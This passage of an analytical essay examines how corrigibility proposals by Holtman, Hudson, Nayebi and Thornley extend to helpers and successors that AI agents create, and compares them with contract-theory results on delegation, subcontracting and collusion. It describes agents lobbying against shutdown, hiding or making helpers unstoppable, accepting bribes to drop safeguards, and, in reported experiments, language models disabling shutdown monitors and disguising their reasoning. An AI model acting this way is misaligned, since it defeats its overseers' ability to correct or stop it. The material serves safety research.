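Holtman treats helpers, which work for the agent, separately from successors, which replace it. His example is an agent that runs a car factory and can make either ten petrol cars or ten electric cars each turn. An electric car always earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. The agent can also give up some production to lobby to delay the press.

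To remove the incentive to lobby, Holtman adds a one-off correction when the button is pressed. In simplified notation, the correction is

$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world apart from the agent's reward function. An agent starting from $x$ would earn $V_N(x)$ with the normal reward function and $V_S(x)$ with the shutdown reward function. The corrected agent stops lobbying.

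Holtman then lets the agent build a second line that makes only petrol cars and is run by a helper. The agent can choose between two versions of the helper that cost the same, one that stops when the main agent sends a signal and one that never stops. An agent without the correction lobbies, but it builds the stoppable version because it expects to lose 2 on every petrol car made after the press. The corrected agent doesn't lobby, but it is indifferent between the two helpers. Utility indifference fails for the same reason: an unstoppable helper lowers $V_S(x)$, so the correction rises to cover the loss.

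Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 whenever $V_S(x)$ falls below 5. If the helper can't be stopped, it loses 20 on each turn after the button press, while the main line can earn only 10 from electric cars, so $V_S(x)$ is negative and the penalty applies. With a stoppable helper, the factory loses 10 in total on the first turn, while the signal takes effect, and then earns 10 on each later turn. The agent builds the stoppable helper and still doesn't lobby. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the correction. The agent again avoided the unstoppable helper, but it resumed some lobbying.

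The penalty works here because the shutdown reward counts petrol cars. A helper that makes only petrol engines doesn't affect the count of finished cars, so none of these agents has a reason to make it stoppable. Holtman considers adding a penalty for any unstoppable helper, but this would require defining both "helper" and "stopped". He illustrates the problem with a hobby club that the agent sets up and subsidises, where people enjoy building engines for its cars. After the button press, the agent would probably stop the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using something like property rights to decide where the agent's responsibility ends.

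For helpers with such partial tasks, he finally relies on an incentive that he expects capable agents to have anyway. An agent that doesn't know which tasks it will need done later benefits from helpers it can stop and redirect. This is a weak basis for the duty because the incentive is for the maker to keep control, which doesn't guarantee that people have control. The incentive may also reverse under a penalty on gains in ability, since the maker then has a reason to give up control.

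Holtman has a stronger argument about successors. His agent's reward function is part of the physical world, so the agent can change it or create a successor with a different one. The agent judges such changes by its current reward function. The correction $f_c$ then helps the designers, because it subtracts what an agent with an intact shutdown reward function would earn rather than what the altered successor will earn.

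For example, let $V_N(x)$ be 80 and $V_S(x)$ be 50, so the correction is 30. An intact successor earns 50 after the press, for a total of 80. A successor with an altered shutdown reward function chooses worse actions by the original standard and earns perhaps 40, for a total of 70. If there is some chance of a press, the agent has a reason to avoid the alteration. A bad helper causes no such loss, because it is part of $x$ and lowers both the actual earnings and $V_S(x)$.

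Holtman's proof has three conditions. The agent's best action must always leave its reward function untouched. Neither the rewards nor the physics of the world may depend on which of the relevant reward functions the agent currently has. An improved design in his appendix does not need the condition on physics, but he thinks some form of the first condition is unavoidable.

That condition can fail if somebody offers the agent a bribe. In one simulation, the agent can receive free petrol cars in exchange for removing $f_c$. It refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function increases the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty may lead the agent to devote extensive resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatens to alter its reward function.

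### Hudson's right of refusal

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) first lets the agent refuse updates to its goal without penalty. An update is any change of goal, including shutdown, that people send through a designated channel. If the agent can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to disable the channel. Hudson then changes the agent's reward so that the agent doesn't refuse.

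Each action now has two versions. The agent refuses updates if it takes $a_0$ and accepts them if it takes $a_1$, but the physical action is the same. If $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the value of the refusing version under the original goal $G$, the new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

The last term is a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The agent receives the reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and ignores all later rewards.

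A robot might expect a reward of 0.80 if it walks straight to its target and refuses any shutdown on the way, and 0.70 if it takes a detour to disable the shutdown signal. If it accepts shutdown, it gets the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a bonus of 0.05. Walking straight then scores 0.85 if it accepts shutdown and 0.80 if it refuses, while the detour scores at most 0.75. So the robot walks straight and accepts shutdown, even though this may prevent it from reaching the target.

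If people could stop a helper and the maker could not refuse on its behalf, the maker would value that helper less than one that people could not stop. Hudson therefore extends the right of refusal to all "secondary agents", meaning the maker's helpers and successors and any agents that they create. The maker's reward is now calculated on the assumption that it refuses updates for all of them, so a helper's openness to correction no longer lowers its value to the maker.

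This removes one motive for building unstoppable helpers, but such a helper might still be cheaper or more capable. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Let $A_{\text{NRC}}$ be the set of actions that create any other kind of agent. Hudson subtracts a penalty $\delta_P$ for these actions before applying the original method:

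$$R_P(s,a) = Q_G(s,a) - \delta_P\,\mathbb{1}[a \in A_{\text{NRC}}], \qquad R_{RC}(s,a_i) = Q_{G_P}(s,a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

$G_P$ is the goal of maximising $R_P$ one turn at a time. The final reward is the value of the action with refusal, minus any penalty for creating the wrong kind of agent, plus the bonus for accepting updates. The penalty must exceed the range of $Q_G$. If action values run from 2 to 12, a penalty of 10.1 lowers the value of the best forbidden action to 1.9, below that of the worst permitted action.

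Hudson's Theorem 3.6 establishes that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and that, until the first request for an update, the agent does as well as one that pursues $G_P$ directly. The theorem assumes that the original goal doesn't value having any particular goal for its own sake, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has, apart from effects on the goal itself.

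Hudson describes this as having no performance penalty, but the theorem compares performance under $G_P$, which already includes the penalty on creation. If creating the best unstoppable helper would score 12 under the original goal and the best permitted action would score 9, the agent loses 3 points of performance on that goal, though this may be a good trade.

The duty provably passes to each generation of agents, because an agent never has a reason to take an action in $A_{\text{NRC}}$, which by definition contains every action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. Most of the practical difficulty is therefore in defining this set. Hudson assumes that designers know it and leaves a full definition to other work. For the near term, he suggests approximating it with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

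This approximation would miss an orchestrator that writes a careless prompt for an existing model, or an agent that pays somebody to run a program. The right of refusal gives the agent less reason to look for such gaps, which is an advantage over simply banning helpers. But it also gives the agent the power to refuse the shutdown of all its descendants, so designers depend on training to keep the agent from using that power.

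### What Hudson's experiments tested

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent in a gridworld had to cross two squares to reach its goal. Each square had a 90% chance of shutting it down, but only one was a designated channel. The agent could press a button to disable either square, and it could refuse a shutdown from the designated one. It was meant to disable only the undesignated square. Hudson trained each design with 64 random seeds.

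With both squares active at the start, the transformed agent accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum that a 90% signal allows, compared with 6% for a standard agent. Hudson also tested an agent that could not refuse, which never accepted a shutdown in this setting and pressed the button to disable the designated square in 62.5% of runs. Simply denying an agent the right to refuse can encourage it to interfere with the channel.

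In the second experiment, an agent collected fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that made it collect only ripe fruit. In the environment with the most fruit, the transformed agent accepted about 98% of updates and the standard agent about 5%. Giving the agent a large reward for each update produced a similar rate, 96%, but an agent with that reward often ignored nearby ripe fruit and looked for unripe fruit it could pick under supervision, in order to receive an update.

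In the third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Hudson's table gives averages over the three models.

| Instructions | Exploited the tests | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise reasoning |
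| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | not offered | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown, though Hudson supplied it only in the prompt. The models still cheated as often as before. This was intended, because the transformation keeps the original goal and only makes the agent accept correction.

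No agent in these experiments created another, so the results support the method for a single agent but don't test the penalty on $A_{\text{NRC}}$ or the extended right of refusal. A direct test would let a model write instructions for a helper, let a monitor shut down either of them, and measure how often the model tried to protect the helper.

### Nayebi's inherited objectives

Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives and ranks them. The agent should wait for human approval before acting, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, keep its impact low, and do its task. The total is

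$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0.$$

The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure on the safety objectives. On the first objective, for example, the agent scores 1 if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

The multi-round version includes an action $\text{spawn}(\theta)$, which starts a new agent, or helper, from $\theta$, which can be source code, model weights or a prompt. The state of the world also lists all active helpers. Nayebi defines a policy as corrigible only if every helper it spawns meets the same safety conditions in all future rounds, including the condition on spawning.

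Theorem 3 limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes a high-impact step in any of $T$ rounds:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon_\gamma\, C_\Delta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_\gamma$ combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning. $C_\Delta$ is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum grows from about 17 for ten rounds to about 339,000 for a hundred, so a long task requires extremely small errors.

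The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward in one round. The margin for low impact is smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, or $\gamma < 1/9$. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, but that calculation leaves out how the ranking forces the higher weights to rise with $\alpha_4$. For larger values of $\gamma$, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards. Without a cap, even $\gamma = 0.1$ makes the sum about 1.1 billion for ten rounds.

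Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new agent receives its maker's five objectives, and the proof doesn't derive this inheritance. Theorem 3 therefore assumes that an agent can build only corrigible helpers, and doesn't show that an agent with these objectives would choose to build them. Its bound doesn't count the creation of an unsafe helper as a failure. Even helpers that inherit the objectives can make their own errors, so the chance of at least one failure may grow with the number of helpers.

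Word-for-word copying also leaves some references unclear. If the maker's second objective is to preserve "the off switch", a copy of that objective might refer to the maker's switch or the helper's own. A helper told to wait for approval might wait for a person or for its maker. The designer has to specify which one is meant for each new agent, as with a copied impact penalty.

Nayebi's first objective gives some protection against helpers that fall outside the definition of spawning. The agent should wait for approval before any action, so people can reject each proposed helper, but they would have to judge whether it is safe.

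### Why nobody can check every successor

Nayebi's Proposition 4 shows that no procedure can make this judgement correctly for every agent. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for all programs.

No checker can always tell whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program $P$, a developer could build an agent that runs $P$ step by step, violates corrigibility if $P$ finishes, and otherwise remains harmless forever. A checker that always gave the right answer for such agents could tell whether any program would finish, which is impossible. Nayebi extends the argument to checkers that use several proposed methods of AI oversight.

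Proposition 4 concerns arbitrary agents over unlimited time. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular helper is safe, or allowing only kinds of helper that people know how to check. Nayebi doubts that people would restrict agents in this way. But an agent's designers may be able to restrict the helpers it creates, even if they can't restrict other people's agents. Proposition 4 is therefore a reason to limit the permitted kinds of helper to those that can be checked.

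Nayebi also proposes checking only a fixed number of rounds, which avoids the halting problem, but a helper could pass this check and misbehave one round later. The proposed test is also less strict than the definition of safety, which requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. The test runs the agent repeatedly and approves it if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so a helper that violated corrigibility in one run out of twenty would usually pass.

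### Thornley's reply on copies and hidden helpers

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes making agents neutral about when they shut down by giving them preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one history that ends at turn ten to another that ends at turn ten, but not to one that ends at turn twenty. It therefore won't give anything up merely to run longer.

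Thornley considers agents that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown, and gives two reasons why creating helpers need not undermine this. An exact copy of such an agent has the same preferences, so it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown either. Such an agent also would not give anything up to hide new agents from people who might shut them down.

The argument from copying is sound for exact copies, but an agent will often prefer a cheaper or more specialised helper. Whether the agent would give up some progress towards its goal to hide a helper depends on whose shutdown ends the history. Suppose people will shut the agent down at turn ten whatever it does. Hiding a helper uses up 1 unit of progress, and the helper then adds 5. If the history ends when the agent stops, both options have the same length and hiding the helper is better by 4, so the agent hides it. If the history ends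 when the last helper stops, hiding the helper only makes the history longer, and the agent doesn't give up the unit to do it.

Thornley's reply therefore works if the length covers the whole group, which again requires a way to tell when every helper has stopped. It also works if the maker's goal ignores everything after the maker shuts down, though this would exclude many useful long-term goals.

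Hudson instead objects that such agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain. An agent like this might prepare carefully for that unlikely case, perhaps by building a helper. Hudson adds that Thornley's approach can reduce performance.

### Copying, penalising creation and stopping the group

These proposals pass on the duty in three ways. The agent can give its own objectives to the new agent, it can incur a penalty for creating the wrong kind of agent, or its own duty can remain unmet until the whole group has stopped.

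| Proposal | How the duty reaches the new agent | What designers have to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nayebi | Copying, by definition of the spawn action | Control over every way of creating an agent |
| Thornley | Copying, if the helper is exact | A reason to build only exact copies, or a group-wide measure of length |
| Holtman, for successors | Copying, because the agent protects its reward function | A world where nothing outbids or overpowers that incentive |
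| Holtman, for helpers | A penalty if the helper puts the shutdown goal out of reach | A shutdown reward that counts the helper's effects |
| Hudson | A penalty on creation | A list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents |
| Carey and Everitt | Shutdown of the whole group | A way to tell whether every helper has stopped |

These differences matter when a helper is created in an unexpected way. An agent might write an ordinary-looking script and persuade a contractor to run it on a private server. If the agent never used the official spawn action, Nayebi's rule would not give the script any objectives. Hudson's penalty would apply only if the designers had included writing such scripts in their list. Under Carey and Everitt's condition, the agent would not count as obeying a shutdown request while the script kept working as its helper, however the script had started.

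Making shutdown of the whole group the goal therefore covers the most cases. It also gives the agent that created the helpers, which has the most information about them, an incentive to keep them stoppable. But this incentive depends on how the designers measure success. If the agent loses reward only when people find a helper still running, it can avoid the loss either by making the helper stoppable or by hiding it.

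## What contract theory says about binding an agent who hires others

For decades, economists have studied subcontractors whom the client never meets. Their theory begins with a simpler case, in which a principal needs a decision from one agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. For example, a head office may rely on a manager who knows how much money a project needs but likes large projects. If the head office can't tie the manager's pay to the decision, it can control the manager only by limiting the manager's choices.

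### Delegation as a set of permitted actions

Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, writes it as

$$\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_P(y^*(\theta),\theta)\big], \qquad y^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{y \in D} u_A(y,\theta).$$

The principal chooses a set $D$ of permitted actions. The agent then observes the state of the world, $\theta$, and takes the permitted action it likes best, $y^*(\theta)$. The functions $u_P$ and $u_A$ measure how much the principal and the agent like an action in a given state. A larger set lets the agent use more of its knowledge, but also gives it more room to follow its own preferences.

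In the standard example, $\theta$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose it is the amount of money a project needs, in millions. The principal wants to spend exactly $\theta$, and its loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and $\theta$. The agent's loss is calculated the same way, but its preferred amount is $\theta + 0.2$. An agent with free choice always overspends by 0.2, so the principal's expected loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the principal instead fixes spending at 0.5, the agent's knowledge of $\theta$ goes unused and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

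The best rule is a cap, and Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the condition that determines it. Let $b$ be the agent's bias and $\hat\theta$ the state in which the agent first wants to spend as much as the cap allows. Then

$$\hat\theta + b = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \theta \ge \hat\theta].$$

The left side is the cap. The right side is what the principal would spend if it knew only that the state was at least $\hat\theta$. With $b = 0.2$, the right side is $(1+\hat\theta)/2$, so $\hat\theta$ is 0.6 and the cap is 0.8. The agent overspends by 0.2 in states below 0.6 and spends 0.8 in all the others, which gives an expected loss of

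$$\int_0^{0.6} 0.2^2\, d\theta + \int_{0.6}^{1} (0.8-\theta)^2\, d\theta \approx 0.029.$$

Holmström proved that a single interval of permitted actions is best in this setting. Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed that an interval is still best if the agent's bias varies a little with the state, but that the principal should offer only two actions if the bias varies a lot. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) gives more general conditions for an interval to be best, and shows that they hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are similar enough. In the example, the cap is $1-b$, so a more biased agent gets less discretion, and an agent with a bias of 0.5 or more gets none.

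A cap can also block spending that the principal wants. In state 0.95, the principal would like to spend 0.95 and the agent 1.15, but the agent has to stop at 0.8. Raising the cap would help in that state, but it would also let the agent spend more in state 0.7. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) shows that linking two decisions can help. If there are two such projects, the agent has a bias of 2/3 on each, and the principal treats them separately, the principal does best to set the spending on each itself. But the two parties agree on how much more one project needs than the other, so the principal can instead set the total and let the agent divide it. This halves the combined expected loss, from 0.167 to 0.083.

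### What the cap applies to

The standard model has no helpers, so the following extension is invented and only an illustration. Suppose the agent with a bias of 0.2 can hire a helper who also spends money on the project. If the cap applies to total spending, hiring the helper changes nothing. If it applies only to what the agent itself spends, then in state 0.9 the agent spends 0.8 and has the helper spend another 0.3. Total spending is again $\theta + 0.2$ in every state, as if there were no cap.

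If hiring costs the agent 0.01, in the same units as the losses, the agent hires only in states above 0.7, and the principal's expected loss is 0.038. The agent would stop hiring altogether only if the cost exceeded 0.16. A cap on personal spending therefore works well only if helpers are expensive.

The agent might also hand the whole decision to a helper with a bias of 0.4. A cap of 0.8 on total spending still holds, but the principal chose it for an agent with a bias of 0.2.

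| Rule | Who decides | Principal's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending fixed at 0.5 | Principal | 0.083 |
| No limit | Agent | 0.040 |
| Total capped at 0.8 | Agent | 0.029 |
| Agent's own spending capped at 0.8, free helper | Agent | 0.040 |
| Total capped at 0.8 | Helper with a bias of 0.4 | 0.088 |
| Total capped at 0.6 | Helper with a bias of 0.4 | 0.075 |

When the more biased helper chooses the spending, the original cap leaves the principal worse off than fixing the spending in advance would. The cap still applies, but most of its value came from being suited to the person choosing.

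A cap on total spending works like an outcome penalty, since it doesn't matter who spends the money. A cap on the agent's own spending fails for the same reason as an agent-indexed penalty. Kleiner's fixed total has this weakness too, unless it includes whatever helpers spend. Both kinds of cap forbid the agent to overspend but leave it able to, since it may have 2 million in its account the whole time.

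### When an intermediary sets the helper's limits

In Liang's (2013) *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary*, a principal gives a set of permitted actions to an intermediary who doesn't know the state. The intermediary can remove actions from the set but can't add any. The remaining set goes to an informed agent, who chooses an action from it.

The extra layer does not leave the principal worse off if the intermediary's bias lies between the principal's bias of zero and the final agent's. Suppose the intermediary has a bias of 0.2, the final agent has a bias of 0.4, and the principal wants a cap of 0.6. The intermediary would have preferred a looser cap, so it has no reason to tighten this one and passes it on unchanged. The same holds for longer chains if all the biases point the same way and each intermediary is less strict than its immediate superior.

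An intermediary stricter than the principal causes more trouble. Suppose the final agent has a bias of 0.2 and the intermediary has one of −0.1, so it prefers to spend too little. If the principal permits everything up to 0.8, the intermediary lowers the cap to 0.6, and the principal's expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.040. Liang's solution is to leave a gap in the permitted set. With these biases, the principal should permit everything up to about 0.47, and also exactly 0.73. The intermediary can then no longer set its preferred cap of 0.6, and it leaves 0.73 available to the final agent because a cap of 0.47 would be too low in many states. The principal's expected loss falls to 0.032.

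In this chain, a ceiling always binds the final agent, but a permission may not reach it. The principal can ensure that nobody spends more than 0.8, but can't ensure that the final agent stays free to spend 0.7. Armstrong's theorem has the opposite pattern, in which a floor on ability carries over and a ceiling doesn't. The patterns differ because Liang's ceiling applies to the final decision, while Armstrong's applies to what the maker could do.

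### When subcontracting costs the principal nothing

A principal who can pay for results has more ways to control a chain. If communication and calculation are free, agents don't collude, and the principal keeps its commitments, delegation can at best match central control. This follows from the revelation principle, a basic result in contract theory. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains that a central office can reproduce the outcome of any division of authority by having everyone report what they know and then follow instructions. Economists therefore ask when delegation does as well as central control.

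Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that the right monitoring and the right order of contracting can completely remove the incentive problems that delegation adds. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, lists three conditions for a contractor who hires a subcontractor:

1. The principal observes either how much the contractor produces itself or what it pays the subcontractor.
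2. The principal and the contractor agree on their contract before the contractor communicates with the subcontractor.
3. The contractor cares only about its average profit, and nothing limits how much it can lose.

An invented example shows why each is needed. A contractor can make a part at a cost of 5. The principal doesn't know this cost, so it has to leave the contractor a profit and pays 6. A subcontractor could make the part at a cost only it knows, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so it accepts an offer of $p$ with probability $p/10$. The contractor saves $5-p$ if the subcontractor accepts, so its best offer is 2.50. The principal would save $6-p$, so it would have offered 3. Left alone, the contractor outsources 25% of the time, when the principal would prefer 30%.

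The principal can correct this by paying 7 for a part that the subcontractor makes. The contractor's best offer to the subcontractor then rises to 3. The contractor earns 4 on each outsourced part, or 1.20 on average, which the principal recovers by charging a fee of 1.20 in advance. The principal's expected cost is 5.10, the same as if it had dealt with the subcontractor directly.

Without the first condition, the principal couldn't tell which parts to pay the higher price for. Without the second, the contractor could ask about the subcontractor's cost first and refuse the contract whenever that cost was above 3. The third matters because the subcontractor turns down the offer 70% of the time, and the contractor then loses 0.20 after paying the fee. A contractor that couldn't bear this loss wouldn't agree to the fee.

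Mookherjee and Reichelstein showed that a hierarchy with any number of layers can match central control if the three conditions hold and the hierarchy follows the way production divides into departments. Contracts pass down the hierarchy, managers send cost reports up, and production targets come back down. Delegation can even do better than common forms of central control when agents can't communicate everything they know, because the contractor can act on details it couldn't put into a report.

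Real hierarchies seem to do worse. In Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, each layer of management loses a fixed share of output. If each layer keeps 90%, five layers keep 59%. Williamson cited psychology experiments in which much of the information people passed along a chain disappeared, even though each person was satisfied that they had kept the important parts. But as Mookherjee notes, the model assumes the loss at each layer, and later work has only partly explained it.

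In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) study a principal that never talks to the subcontractor and can only restrict which contracts an intermediary may offer. They prove that the principal can achieve any outcome available under central control, provided that the subcontractor would still take part and report honestly after learning everything the intermediary knows. This extra condition is needed because the intermediary's choice of offer can reveal its private information to the subcontractor.

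In one of Thereze and Vaidya's applications, a division of an organisation buys goods from a supplier and cares too little about the budget. The best rule caps the division's expected spending and gives it full flexibility below the cap. Under some further assumptions, the organisation only has to set a maximum price for each quantity, and the division can offer any contracts below those prices. This extends the single-agent cap to an agent who writes contracts for somebody else, but it doesn't extend to every problem. If two partners jointly own an asset and one of them has to make the offers to the other, there is no way to restrict the offers so that the asset always goes to the partner who values it more, even when their shares are similar enough for central control to achieve this. Thereze and Vaidya also assume that the principal can observe the subcontracts, which rules out hidden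 deals.

### Hidden subcontracts and collusion

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the working paper for a 1986 article, removes that assumption. In his example, a worker makes parts that may be faulty. The principal sees only how many parts arrive, while a supervisor tests a sample and can understate the number of faults. If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, so the principal can reward the worker according to the report.

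Now suppose that the supervisor and the worker can make a private agreement afterwards. If a clean report raises the worker's pay by 40, the worker can offer the supervisor 20 to hide the faults, and both gain. Paying the supervisor more for a clean report doesn't help, since the two can still agree to report no faults and share the money. In this example, the supervisor is useless to the principal at any level of pay. Tirole shows that the result is the same whether the principal pays the worker directly or lets the supervisor do it.

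He gives one exception, which applies when the outcome is money and the supervisor cares only about average income. The supervisor can then take all the profits and losses and pay the principal a fixed amount, which gives the supervisor every reason to make the worker work well. But this again requires a supervisor who can bear large losses. Mookherjee's survey reports that limited liability and risk aversion both make delegation costly even without collusion.

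The payments that make delegation work can also encourage collusion. In the parts example, the principal pays 7 for an outsourced part and 6 for one the contractor makes. The contractor could make a part, claim the subcontractor made it, and share the extra 1 with the subcontractor.

Economists disagree about whether delegation is a good response to collusion. Baliga and Sjöström found many cases in which a principal lost nothing by contracting with one agent and letting that agent pay the other. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, where suppliers have private costs, delegating to one supplier was always worse than central control. A subcontractor who can also deal with the principal has more bargaining power, so the contractor can't reduce the price or the amount it outsources as much. Mookherjee suggests that the results differ partly because the first model has a single indivisible output,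 while the second lets the contractor vary how much it outsources.

### Clauses that contractors have to pass down

In US federal procurement, some clauses in a prime contract require the contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts. Lawyers call these flow-down clauses. The government usually has no contract with the subcontractor, so without such a clause, a contractual duty to protect sensitive data, for example, might bind only the prime contractor. If the clause must also appear in the subcontractor's own subcontracts, the duty can reach the end of a chain of any length.

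Hudson's recursive corrigibility has the same structure, since it includes a duty to pass the same duty on. As with copied objectives, the wording can take on the wrong meaning when copied. If the clause requires reporting breaches to "the client", the subcontractor might report to the prime contractor, who may prefer that the government never finds out. The drafter also has to decide whether renting a server or hiring a temporary worker counts as a subcontract. And a contractor that hides a subcontract can leave the clause out of it.

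Tirole cites limits on subcontracting as some evidence that principals worry about private deals. He quotes an older study of US weapons procurement, which found that "contractors have seldom been given a free hand in making subcontracting decisions". He adds that the limits may have a different purpose, such as making contractors supervise their subcontractors more closely. The practice shows that a large buyer doesn't rely only on its contract with the prime contractor, but it is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

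### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

An agent can pass a clause down to the agents it creates only if somebody has written that clause. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have the same basic problem as contracts. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, thinking and drafting take effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Designers likewise can't foresee everything an AI system might do, and they don't know how to turn some goals into a reward the system can learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

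Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A person with an equally short contract would walk around the vase, because human contracts include implied terms, which come from law, custom and the prospect of losing money or a reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to work out what the surrounding norms require, as people do. They think writing a particular community's norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

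Delegation adds another incomplete contract. Suppose designers have taught the robot to avoid vases, and it hires a helper with the instruction "carry these boxes". A human helper would assume roughly the same implied terms as a human who hired them. An artificial helper might have only the instruction, or it might know the norms from its training but have no reason to follow them. The gap in the first reward function can therefore reappear in the helper, even after the designers have closed it in the robot.

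*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output. An orchestrator's output includes its instructions to its helpers, so designers would have to assign rewards to every instruction it might give as well as to its answers to people.

Economists have also studied what to do when a principal can measure only some of an agent's work. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, tying a teacher's pay to test scores leads the teacher to neglect creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may be better, even though the school could easily reward the scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this reasoning to AI systems that get strong rewards for whatever is easiest to measure. If an AI agent can create helpers, a designer who rewards speed and penalises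 only the damage the agent does itself would create a similar distortion, because the agent gains by passing risky work to a helper.

Another remedy is to "sell the firm to the agent". An owner who keeps all the profits has a reason to care about everything that affects those profits, including how well subcontractors behave. For an AI system, this would mean a reward based on the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded according to advertising income or bad publicity. This is close to Tirole's exception, in which the supervisor takes all the profits and losses. Such a reward would make a maker care about its helpers' effects, but only those the designers measure.

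### AI agents that hire AI agents

Recent work applies these models to AI agents. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers an agent that privately chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. More tokens improve the result, with diminishing returns. The principal pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of the value of the output. The paper finds the thresholds of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches from one model to another, and derives the best share for the principal to offer. It presents the problem as one that will increasingly arise between AI agents, as orchestrators hire specialists in open markets.

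A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of an extra layer. A large model produces work worth 12 at a cost of 3, and a small one produces work worth 6 at a cost of 1. An agent that receives a share $\alpha$ chooses the large model if $12\alpha - 3 \ge 6\alpha - 1$, so $\alpha$ has to be at least 1/3. At $\alpha = 1/3$, the principal keeps 8.

Now an orchestrator sits between the principal and the agent. It does no work itself but decides what share to pay the agent. To get the large model, it has to pay the agent a third of the value, which is 4. To get the small model, it only has to cover the cost of 1. If the orchestrator's own share of the value is $\alpha$, it prefers the large model when $12\alpha - 4 \ge 6\alpha - 1$, so $\alpha$ has to be at least 1/2. The principal gets the same work as before but keeps 6 instead of 8. If the principal offered the orchestrator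 only 1/3, the orchestrator would pay for the small model, and quality would fall without any visible breach of contract. Mookherjee's three conditions remove this problem, for example by letting the principal charge the orchestrator a fee in advance.

Other papers focus more on what a contract between agents should contain. *Agent Contracts* (2026) treats contract writing as a skill that orchestrators need. Its helpers can hire further helpers on the same terms, as long as the resources they hand out obey conservation laws. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that a helper may not receive more authority than its maker had. Both rules resemble Liang's chain, in which each level can shrink the permitted set but can't widen it. They limit what the maker can grant, but not everything the helper can do. For instance, a helper might already have its own access to a bank account,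 which software permissions would have to handle separately.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) replaces the threat of punishment with a mechanism that checks a proof before it carries out each of the agent's actions. The paper proves that the contract's constraints hold for every agent that acts through the mechanism, including a malicious one. This removes the need to trust the agent's motives, but the contract can still be incomplete. The paper cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the point that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. It also develops the method only for one agent under one contract. To cover helpers, the mechanism would have to control all their actions too.

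### Helpers without assets or legal liability

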